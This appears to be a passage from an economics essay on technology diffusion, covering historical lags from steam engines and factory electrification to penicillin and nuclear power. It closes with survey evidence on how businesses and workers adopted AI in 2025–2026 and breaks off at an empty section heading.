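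The delay shrank most in poorer countries. The trend lines in WIPO's working paper imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 39 years to reach an advanced economy and 94 to reach a developing one. For a technology invented in 1973, both delays are about 14 years. The delay in advanced economies, where new technology usually has its first large effects, thus took about a century to halve.

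The variation between countries in WIPO's estimates for each technology helps to explain this. In the table below, a tenth of countries had a shorter lag than the "fast" country, and a tenth had a longer lag than the "slow" one.

| Technology | Invented | Lag, fast country | Lag, median country | Lag, slow country | Slow country adopts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 35 | 140 | 171 | 1950 |
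| Telegraph | 1835 | 9 | 49 | 91 | 1926 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 1 | 54 | 92 | 1968 |
| Cars | 1885 | 12 | 34 | 66 | 1951 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 6 | 24 | 53 | 1956 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 1990 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 1992 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2013 |

In the countries that adopted new technologies fastest, the delay did not clearly shrink between the telegraph and the mobile phone. Each figure is based on only a handful of countries.

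Lags in the slow countries fell greatly, mainly because so many technologies arrived at about the same time. WIPO's sample includes 18 technologies dating from 1779 to 1924, and for 17 of them, the slow country adopted the technology between 1945 and 1972. A country that begins to industrialise in the 1950s may adopt eighteenth-century spinning machines and twentieth-century aeroplanes together, so the lag for aeroplanes is much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found a similar pattern in Japan and the East Asian "Tigers", where lags fell sharply during periods of rapid growth. A country can catch up this way only once, so these declines are no reason to expect lags to keep falling in places that have already caught up.

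Some of the bunching may come from the statistics. About half of the countries in WIPO's sample have a lag of 69 years for tractors, which WIPO dates from 1892, and about half have a lag of 51 years for fertiliser, which it dates from 1910. Both lags put adoption in 1961. So many countries are very unlikely to have started using both in the same year, so 1961 is probably the year the data begin.

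Recent inventions have also had no time to show long lags. Suppose that countries' adoption lags had always been spread evenly between 0 and 60 years, and that the records stopped in 2003. The average recorded lag for a technology invented in 1900 would be 30 years. For one invented in 1973, the records would include only countries that adopted it within 30 years, so the average would be 15. For one invented in 1983, it would be 10. Lags would seem to have fallen by two thirds even though they hadn't changed. The choice of technologies makes this worse, because a technology invented in 2009 that will take fifty years to spread can't be in any dataset yet.

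This bias can't account for the whole decline. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950, and their records cover more than a century after the invention of the car, long enough to show lags of much more than 40 years. Few countries still lack modern mobile networks, either. WIPO reports that 4G coverage has largely levelled off and 5G reached half of the world's population in under five years.

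But the mobile networks appear to have spread so quickly partly because of how WIPO dates inventions. It counts solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and electric vehicles from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, but it counts 2G, 3G and 4G from their first commercial service, in Finland, Japan and Norway, after years of development. Each generation also reused much of what the previous one had put in place, including masts and a public that was used to carrying phones. In these respects 4G is more like a new model of the mobile phone than a new invention. WIPO places ChatGPT's arrival in nearly every country within days at the extreme end of the trend, but that too is counted from the product's public release. The method also accepts adoption dates up to ten years before the invention, and this imprecision matters little for the telegraph but a great deal when the average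 lag is two years.

The exception for electric vehicles is just as doubtful. WIPO's data on them begin in 2010, 37 years after the 1973 prototype, and the average lag is also 37 years, with hardly any difference between countries. The result seems to depend almost entirely on those two dates. Counting from the electric cars that people drove in the 1890s would add about eighty years to the lag, and counting from the first models with modern batteries would remove most of it. WIPO may well be right that the lag was long because electric vehicles needed charging networks and government incentives arrived late, but this estimate is poor evidence for that explanation.

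Household goods provide a cleaner test, because researchers can track their spread within a single country. WIPO describes a study by Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that Americans began buying between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take over ten years to go from a few early buyers to near saturation, and by the 1980s it took about half as long. He attributed the change to factors including higher incomes, low unemployment and, for some products, infrastructure that already existed. This is good evidence that diffusion can speed up even in a rich country. But a family that buys a microwave oven doesn't have to retrain anyone or reorganise its work, so the result may not carry over to firms.

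There is much less sign of acceleration between science and the finished product. Mansfield's figure of seven years was for 1975 to 1985, and an earlier estimate for 1953 to 1973 was 7.2 years. Two American studies of drugs, from 1991 and 2003, put the time from the start of clinical testing to approval at 8.2 and 7.5 years. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) reports that the time between the early and late stages of clinical trials has changed little, though it differs between areas of medicine. It also warns that speeding up one treatment may delay others. The pace isn't fixed, however, and *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years.

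### Arriving sooner, but used less

Even if adoption lags are getting shorter, the use of technology may not be catching up with knowledge. Comin and Mestieri estimated intensity of use as well as lags, by comparing how much of a technology countries used after allowing for income and when they started using it. Outside the West, average intensity was about half the Western level, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. Their trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 at 55% of Western intensity and one from 1970 at 26%.

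They acknowledge that the gap may have widened in a single step around 1860, although steady widening fits their estimates better. A single step would leave the gap large but stable, whereas if the widening continues, each new technology would be used more unequally than the last. Either way, relative to the West, poorer countries were getting new technologies sooner than they had gotten the oldest ones, but using them less intensively.

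Around 1910, for example, cotton mills in many countries had the same kinds of spindles and looms, and most of the differences in their productivity came from how intensively they used these machines. Whole countries can be decades behind in how much they use a technology. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, and Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989.

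Comin and Mestieri then put their estimates into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, differences in adoption lags and intensity of use could account for about three quarters of that increase. Lags were important in the nineteenth century, but the divergence in the twentieth came from intensity. These results are not direct measurements, and they don't explain why intensity differed. They do suggest that getting a technology early does little to raise a country's income if the technology is then little used.

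WIPO sees signs that the gap in use between developing countries and advanced economies is now closing. It confirms that the gap widened for technologies invented before 1990, though more slowly than Comin and Mestieri had found. The trend reverses for the three later technologies. WIPO estimates that developing countries use 2G at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%.

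Those three technologies are the mobile networks, which WIPO measures by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. A network can't cover more than the whole population, so the 135% must partly result from the model's adjustments for income and time. The corresponding figures are 43% for mobile phones themselves, 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet. WIPO advises care in interpreting the convergence, since recent technologies may simply be cheaper and easier to adapt.

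Wind power is better evidence, because WIPO measures it by the electricity that turbines generate. Developing countries use it 99% as intensively as advanced economies do, compared with an average of 53% for all technologies. But the estimate covers only 32 countries, and another 21 had wind power data that WIPO could not use.

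## Why did some discoveries wait decades while others were used at once?

Average lags do little to explain why some discoveries were used sooner than others. American manufacturers first ran machines on electric motors in 1883 and took until the 1920s to gain much from them, but doctors were X-raying broken bones within weeks of learning that X-rays existed. Comparing individual cases can suggest what held people back, especially when two cases differ in only one or two respects.

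### Electric motors in factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' accounts from the time to describe the drawbacks. All the shafting turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes the whole factory.

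At first, manufacturers who wanted electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. Some firms then switched to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, probably the first large plant to do this, had 43 motors by 1892. The last step was "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

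Unit drive let managers place machines in the order in which the work passed through them, move one without stopping the others, and run overhead cranes through space that belts had filled. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to convert, so they probably overstate the gains, but the energy savings were tiny by comparison. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, and fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

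The table combines horsepower figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* with the productivity indexes he reproduces (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
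| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, but output per hour grew no faster than before. Output per hour rose by 14% in the first decade and 12% in the second, then by 72% in the 1920s.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a product by a fraction s, and a share P of output already comes from firms that use it. The average cost is then 1 − sP times the old cost, and it falls at the rate

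s · (dP/dt) / (1 − sP).

On the logistic curve, P grows fastest when it is one half, and the denominator keeps shrinking after that. Average cost therefore falls fastest just after the halfway point, even if every adopter benefits immediately. David (2000) points out in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that American factories passed 50% adoption at about the time their productivity surged.

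But this can't be the whole explanation. The motors' share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, so the arithmetic alone would predict similar gains in both decades. The likeliest difference is that many factories in the 1920s were using motors in a new way. Devine infers from textbooks, machine designs and engineers' debates that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, since nobody collected statistics on it. (Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, so the 78% in the table overstates how much of the work electricity did.)

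### Why manufacturers waited

Many owners had good reason to keep steam plants they had already paid for. Suppose an old steam plant costs $90 a batch to run, and a new electric one costs $70 to run plus $30 for the building and equipment. If a new steam plant would also need $30 for building and equipment, someone starting from nothing should choose electricity, at $100 a batch against $120 for steam. But the owner of the old plant would lose $10 a batch by switching. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say this explains much of the slow switch to electricity before the 1920s. Firms often added motors to equipment they already had, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

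Electricity was also expensive at first. According to David, its real price fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but ten years later they bought the electricity for 57% of it. Cheap power from utilities mattered most to small firms, which could not afford their own generators. This cheap power depended partly on politics, because utilities could build efficient regional networks more easily once they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

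The machines had to change too. Toolmakers had designed them for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. Converting a factory also did not automatically raise its output, so from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and gave them free engineering help.

David and Wright add a cause that had little to do with electricity. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labour and organise work carefully. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but that could have been wages, electricity or the decade's investment boom. Industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their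 capital. It is harder to tell whether the individual factories that converted were the ones that improved because, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist. That study uses state records from North Carolina instead.

### Steam took even longer

Steam power required much less reorganisation than electricity. A mill owner who replaced a water wheel with a steam engine could keep the same shafts, belts and layout. If reorganisation were the main cause of delay, steam should have spread faster than electricity, but it spread more slowly.

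Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It moved back and forth, so it could not easily turn a wheel. Roots of Progress (2024) notes that the best way to power a factory with an early engine was to pump water upstream and let it run back over a water wheel. James Watt patented his much better engine in 1769, yet British industry got as much power from water as from steam until 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital in 1830.

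The main obstacle to adopting steam power was cost. Producing the same amount of power took 30 pounds of coal with a Newcomen engine, 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Cornwall's tin mines had used high-pressure engines since early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there. Textile mills found them worthwhile only after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s. Until then, many mill owners were wise to keep using water power.

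Crafts estimated steam's contribution to British growth from the increase in engines and the money saved as power became cheaper. For example, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, after allowing for inflation. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved 1.84% of national income, or about 0.05% a year over forty years. He added such savings to the contribution of the engines themselves, did the same for railways, and found that steam had very little effect before 1830 and its largest effect between 1850 and 1875. The largest effect therefore came at least 80 years after Watt's patent, and the published version, Crafts (2004), gives the delay as about a hundred years. The method leaves out indirect effects, such as larger factories and denser cities, but Crafts thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

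The railways were much quicker, though they needed more new infrastructure than almost anything before them. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital in British railways was worth 30% of a year's national income. A need for infrastructure evidently doesn't cause a long delay if investors expect a good return and can raise the money.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

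In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but barely grew from 1966 to 1989. Paul David answered in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" that computers in the late 1980s were at roughly the stage electric motors had reached in 1900. According to his later article, computers provided about half a percent of the services that American business got from its equipment in 1979 and 14% in 1990.

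David also saw a resemblance in how firms used computers and electric motors. They began with what was easiest to organise. Many bought personal computers and used them as terminals for the mainframes they already had, much as mills had used motors to turn the old shafts. People produced more and better-looking documents, but firms seldom reconsidered how the work as a whole was done.

Productivity growth then picked up and was rapid from 1995 to 2005. This fits David's account, though he had avoided predicting it. He thought the history of electricity showed only that it was too early in 1990 to be disappointed in computers, and that their path would depend on decisions firms and governments had yet to make. A simpler explanation for the early years is that computers and software were still too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that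 they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Crafts suggests that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of information technology, since it contributed more to American growth between 1974 and 1990 than steam did to British growth in any comparable period.

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* summarises how Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea of a slow start into a theory about measuring productivity. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, much of the investment they make alongside it goes into new procedures, training and management experience. The statistics count the people who do this work as an input, but usually don't count what they create as an output.

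Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. It installs new software, and for three years ten of the workers redesign procedures and train the others. During that time the firm makes 90 units a year with the same number of workers, so its measured productivity is 10% lower. The ten workers are also producing a better way of running the firm, but that measure doesn't count it.

In the fourth year the ten people go back to ordinary work, and with the new procedures the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% in a year. But this exaggerates the improvement, because the firm is now drawing on three years of their work, worth 30 units, that nobody recorded as capital. If such capital normally has to earn 20% a year, 6 of the 15 extra units are the return on that investment. The true gain in productivity over the whole period is about 9%. A graph of measured productivity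 over time dips and then climbs past its starting point, which gives the "productivity J-curve" its name.

Across the whole economy, measured productivity is too low while firms build up unrecorded capital faster than other capital, and too high later, when that unrecorded capital contributes to output. The three economists estimate the missing investment from the stock market, since investors may value a firm's procedures and skills even if these don't appear in its accounts. They estimate that American statistics missed about 0.55% of output in 2017 because of investment in AI.

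Share prices are an unreliable guide because they also reflect monopoly power and optimism. A more basic problem is that a firm wasting money on a useless system would show the same dip in productivity. David warns that firms spend a good deal on "blind alleys" in such transitions. Anyone who takes weak productivity figures as the start of a J-curve therefore needs other evidence that firms are building something useful. The J-curve also explains only part of the experience with electricity, since much of what factories added before 1920 was equipment that statisticians did count, such as motors.

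### The tractor, or when waiting pays

Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. American farmers could buy tractors powered by internal combustion engines from about 1910, but few did so before 1920, and the number of tractors was still growing in 1960. For a long time economists found this slow adoption puzzling and looked for obstacles such as ignorance or lack of credit.

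Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed in 2014 that the slow spread of the tractor can be explained without assuming that farmers lacked knowledge or access to machines. In their model, which Stokey (2020) describes in *Technology Diffusion*, farmers know everything they need to know and can rent any machine at a competitive price. They can get power from tractors and drivers or from horses and handlers, and they always choose the cheapest combination. When Manuelli and Seshadri put the actual changes in prices, wages and tractor quality into the model, it reproduced the tractor's slow spread quite well.

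Wages were the main reason farmers took up tractors when they did. Suppose a tractor costs $300 a year more than horses but saves 1,000 hours of work. It is worth buying only if labour costs more than 30 cents an hour. Early tractors were also less durable and less capable than later ones. The price of a tractor, adjusted for quality, fell most sharply before 1920, but labour was still cheap and most farmers kept their horses. Farm wages were roughly constant until the mid-1930s. They then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War, and tractors spread fastest during this rise.

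The model's good fit doesn't prove that farmers faced no other obstacles. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated some of its parameters from the same history it explains, and a farmer in the Depression who had to buy a tractor took a bigger risk than one who could rent one by the season. But the model shows that a technology can take decades to spread even if nobody makes a mistake.

The tractor is consistent with the claim that people eventually use every technique they could profit from. Farmers adopted it when it became profitable for them, but this happened at different times for different farmers, so having a working machine does not guarantee its quick use.

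### Scurvy and infection

The delay in preventing scurvy, which killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages, is much harder to defend. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon in the Royal Navy, tested six treatments on twelve men with the disease, giving each treatment to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered far faster than the rest. Lind published the result in 1753, but the navy did not order the general issue of lemon juice until 1795. Fruit from the Mediterranean was expensive, but replacing a crew cost more. As a single organisation, the navy could also have changed its rations by an order.

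However, Lind's understanding of scurvy was less clear than it looks today. He believed that damp air and poor digestion helped to cause the disease, and he didn't conclude that citrus was the only remedy that mattered. To make the juice keep, he recommended heating it into a concentrated syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin C. A captain who tried the syrup and saw no benefit would have had a sensible reason to give up on lemons. Until the vitamin was identified around 1930, nobody could check which juices contained it. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less. People thought they were still using the same remedy, but scurvy came back on a polar expedition in the 1870s.

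Two discoveries in nineteenth-century surgery allow a closer comparison. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton kept a patient unconscious with ether while a Boston surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in London were operating with ether before the end of the year, and its use spread to much of the world during 1847.

Joseph Lister began treating wounds with carbolic acid in Glasgow in 1865, to kill the germs that he thought caused infection, and he published his results in 1867. He later reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died before he adopted the method, and 6 of 40 after he adopted it. Many German surgeons took up antisepsis during the 1870s, but many in Britain and America resisted it for much longer. In 1881 doctors searched for the bullet in President Garfield with unwashed fingers, and he probably died of the infection that followed.

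Antisepsis and anaesthesia were both cheap, needed little equipment and faced no regulatory barriers. The surgeon Atul Gawande compared them in the New Yorker in 2013 and pointed to two differences. Pain is obvious, and ether stopped it within minutes, whereas germs were invisible and an infection took days to appear. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work easier, because the patient no longer screamed and struggled, while antisepsis made it more tedious and used carbolic acid, which burned the skin.

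A surgeon could see ether work in one operation, but he had to compare death rates over dozens of patients to see antisepsis work. If he applied the carbolic acid carelessly, he might find no difference. Visibility is therefore a plausible reason that surgeons adopted ether faster. But antisepsis also took more work, and many doctors rejected the germ theory behind it, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

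### Discoveries that people used quickly

Wilhelm Röntgen announced that he had discovered X-rays at the end of December 1895. By February 1896 doctors in Britain and America were using them to find needles and examine fractures. Many physics laboratories already owned the necessary equipment, a vacuum tube and a source of high voltage, and Röntgen took out no patent. A picture of the bones in a living hand was persuasive without statistics. But the rays came into use before early users knew how dangerous they were, and some of those users suffered burns or died of cancer.

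X-rays were adopted very quickly, but their everyday use in hospitals grew much more slowly. The historian Joel Howell studied the records of the Pennsylvania Hospital, which had an X-ray machine by 1897, and found that its doctors used it on few patients for many years. Routine use required specialists, a place for them in the hospital and doctors in the habit of requesting X-rays.

How quickly penicillin came into use depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he couldn't purify the substance, and few people pursued it for a decade. In 1940 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey showed that it cured infected mice. Their first patient, a policeman, improved for several days in 1941 but died after the supply ran out.

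The remaining obstacle was production, and the war effort removed it. American government scientists found a better way to grow the mould and a more productive strain, officials coordinated the drug companies, and the government bought the output. Some of the companies already knew how to make chemicals by fermentation in large tanks. American production rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Doctors had little to learn because they already gave injections, and they could see dying patients recover. Penicillin came into wide use about sixteen years after Fleming's observation, but only about four years after the experiment on mice.

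The Covid-19 vaccines were quicker still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain began giving people the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. By then researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for about thirty years, and others had studied related coronaviruses. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. Several made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to pay for them. Regulators examined results as they arrived and issued emergency authorisations, but still required trials with tens of thousands of people.

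By the end of 2021, health workers had given about nine billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines. They could use existing clinics and supply chains, although one of the vaccines had to stay extremely cold. But in low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose. Richer governments had ordered early and in bulk, and poorer ones often lacked staff and storage when supplies arrived.

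### From fission to the bomb, and to power stations

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. Almost none of the infrastructure existed beforehand, so the American government built whole towns to produce uranium and plutonium. It spent about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at the peak. The government needed only a few bombs and did not have to persuade many buyers or compete on price.

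Nuclear power began from the same science and also had generous government support. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to the grid in 1954, and Britain opened a larger station in 1956. The industry grew fast for two decades, and many experts expected it to supply most of the world's electricity. Its share peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and had fallen to about 9% by the early 2020s.

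People still disagree about why the growth of nuclear power slowed. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many voters against it and led to stricter rules. But American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and stations were taking longer and costing more to build. Safety rules that changed during construction added to the cost, as did poor management and designs that differed from one station to the next.

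France used similar nuclear technology much more successfully than the United States. After the oil crisis of 1973 its government committed to nuclear power, and one state-owned utility built a series of nearly identical reactors. By about 1990 they supplied roughly three quarters of the country's electricity. American engineers had access to the same knowledge, so the difference must lie in institutions, fuel prices and politics. France had little coal or gas of its own, for instance, while American utilities had plenty of both.

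### What the comparison can establish

The table gives a rough judgement of the conditions that might explain a quick or slow start.

| Case | Could users see the benefit at once? | Could they keep working much as before? | Did most of the equipment exist? | Did a state pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia (quick) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| X-rays (quick) | Yes | At first | Yes | No |
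| Atomic bomb (quick) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penicillin (quick once purified) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Covid-19 vaccines (quick) | No, only in trials | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Citrus for scurvy (slow) | Only at sea, and not reliably | Yes | Yes | Not until 1795 |
| Antisepsis (slow) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unit drive (slow) | Partly | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power (stalled) | Partly | Yes, for users of electricity | No | Yes |

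None of these conditions was present in every case of quick adoption. Anaesthesia and X-rays spread without government help because they were cheap, had visible effects and fitted into what doctors already did. The atomic bomb had none of these advantages, but a government at war was willing to spend almost anything on it. Penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines had some of these advantages and some government money. Neither government money alone, as with nuclear power, nor a cheap product that requires little change, as with lemons, is enough to ensure quick adoption.

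Price is the best-supported explanation for the slow cases. Steam engines and tractors spread as they became better value, and manufacturers had sound financial reasons to keep using old factories. The need to reorganise is the most convincing explanation for why American factories installed motors for twenty years without their productivity growing any faster. The evidence that regulation slowed adoption is more mixed. Regulation raised the cost of nuclear power, but changes in who regulated American utilities helped electricity to spread, and the vaccines reached the public quickly even though they still went through large trials.

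Cases like these can show that a cause is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Historians remember scurvy because the delay in using the cure was scandalous, and the atomic bomb because it was developed so quickly, but most innovations fall between these extremes. Nine cases also can't separate causes that tend to occur together. Four yes-or-no conditions allow sixteen combinations, and the table contains only some of them.

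The starting date is even more open to choice. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and a doctor in Georgia operated with ether in 1842 without publishing it. Counted from Davy's suggestion, anaesthesia took 46 years to come into use, almost as long as the 48 years lemon juice took after Lind's trial. One could defend a later starting date because nobody had yet shown in public that anaesthesia worked, but Lind's defenders could say something similar about scurvy.

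Studies that compare many adopters or many innovations in the same way are more reliable. Griliches found that hybrid corn spread fastest where it raised yields most. Because the basic technology was the same everywhere, this is strong evidence that profit affected how fast it spread. In Mansfield's study of twelve industrial innovations, the time it took for half of the large firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. According to Stokey, the differences in speed depended on how profitable each innovation was and how much it cost relative to a firm's assets. Those two measures, with an allowance for each of the four industries, fit the speeds almost perfectly. However, this close fit is less impressive than it sounds because the model used six estimated numbers to explain only twelve observations, and one innovation, the tin can for beer, noticeably affected the estimates.

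The evidence for profit and cost as causes is therefore better than the evidence for the others. No comparable study in this literature measures how visible a discovery's benefit was or how much reorganisation its use required, so the evidence for those two causes comes mainly from case histories.

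## Is AI being used as fast as it improves?

The spread of AI is much better documented than that of electric motors or antisepsis, which historians have had to piece together from old records. The US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and pollsters, central banks and AI companies now publish figures too. AI has reached people very quickly, and established users are using it much more, but relatively few organisations have changed the way they work because of it.

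AI's capabilities have grown faster than most measures of its use. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, reports that this length has been doubling every several months. In 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at seven months, which means the length more than triples each year. The tests mainly cover software engineering and machine learning, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, so progress may be slower in other kinds of work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. One of its examples of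 AI speeding up research is the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million-dollar prize since 2000.

The tasks AI can complete can keep doubling in length, but the share of workers who use AI can't pass 100%, so no single ratio compares use with capability. A more informative approach is to compare several measures, from whether people have tried AI to how it affects output, and see where growth slows.

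### From trying AI to profiting from it

The table shows how use has changed over roughly the past year. OpenAI announced its latest user numbers in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) gives the polling company Gallup's results for American employees in August 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup) gives those for August 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) charts the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, from chief executives to junior staff.

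| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users reported by OpenAI | over 800 million (Oct 2025) | 1.2 billion (Sept 2026) | OpenAI |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a year or more | 45% (Aug 2025) | 53% (Aug 2026) | Gallup |
| The same, a few times a week or more | 23% | 32% | Gallup |
| The same, daily | 10% | 16% | Gallup |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (early Oct 2026) | Kent Applied |
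| Text generated for firms with ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 | 1 (June 2025) | about 4 (March 2026) | *How Organizations Use AI* |
| AI-using organisations that are scaling it across the enterprise | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who credit AI with any operating profit | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Daily use of AI at work grew by 60% in a year, much faster than occasional use, and in nine months established business customers quadrupled the amount of text they generated. The measures further down the table barely grew. The assumption of a short delay fits AI well, since people take up new models soon after their release. The assumption that use grows as fast as capability is harder to defend, because only the amount of use by existing customers has kept pace.

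The fourfold figure comes from OpenAI's records of its business customers. Total output for all of them rose about sevenfold over the same nine months. If the customers of June 2025 generated one unit then and four by the following March, newer customers generated the other three of the seven, so each group accounted for about half of the growth. Use also accelerated in early 2026 among all customers at once, regardless of when they had joined. *How Organizations Use AI* concludes that the cause was probably something that affected them all, rather than each firm gradually learning to use the product. Better models could be that cause, but so could new features.

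However, more text doesn't necessarily mean more work. Newer models may write longer answers, and an employee who switches from a personal account to the company's appears in these records as new use. The customers are also unusual. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Adopters also tended to have spent more per employee on research and on running the organisation before ChatGPT existed. This is consistent with AI requiring complementary investment, but these firms may also just have more office work that AI can do.

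For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms in the four countries used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

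The executives' 1.5 hours probably understate how much their staff use AI. In OpenAI's records, early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in their firm, while executives send fewer. The three-year window also begins soon after ChatGPT's release, and a firm that adopted AI in mid-2025 would have had only a few months to show results.

Few organisations have reorganised their work around AI. In a May 2026 Gallup survey of employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, while 65% said it had improved their own productivity. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), which covers later Gallup results, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in collaboration. Many firms seem to be adopting AI the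 way the Connecticut mill adopted electricity in 1895, when it replaced its steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts.

McKinsey's results suggest that a little over a quarter of AI-using organisations have fundamentally redesigned some of their work. The proportion is nearly three quarters among "high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit, and significant value, to AI. This is weak evidence that redesigning work raises profits, because managers whose firms are doing well may be more willing to credit AI, and profitable firms can more easily afford to reorganise.

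*Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) reports some reasons executives gave for holding back. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Banks worry about liability if an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. These costs have risen even though each unit of AI output has become cheaper, because the amount organisations consume has grown faster than the price has fallen.

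### Why the surveys disagree

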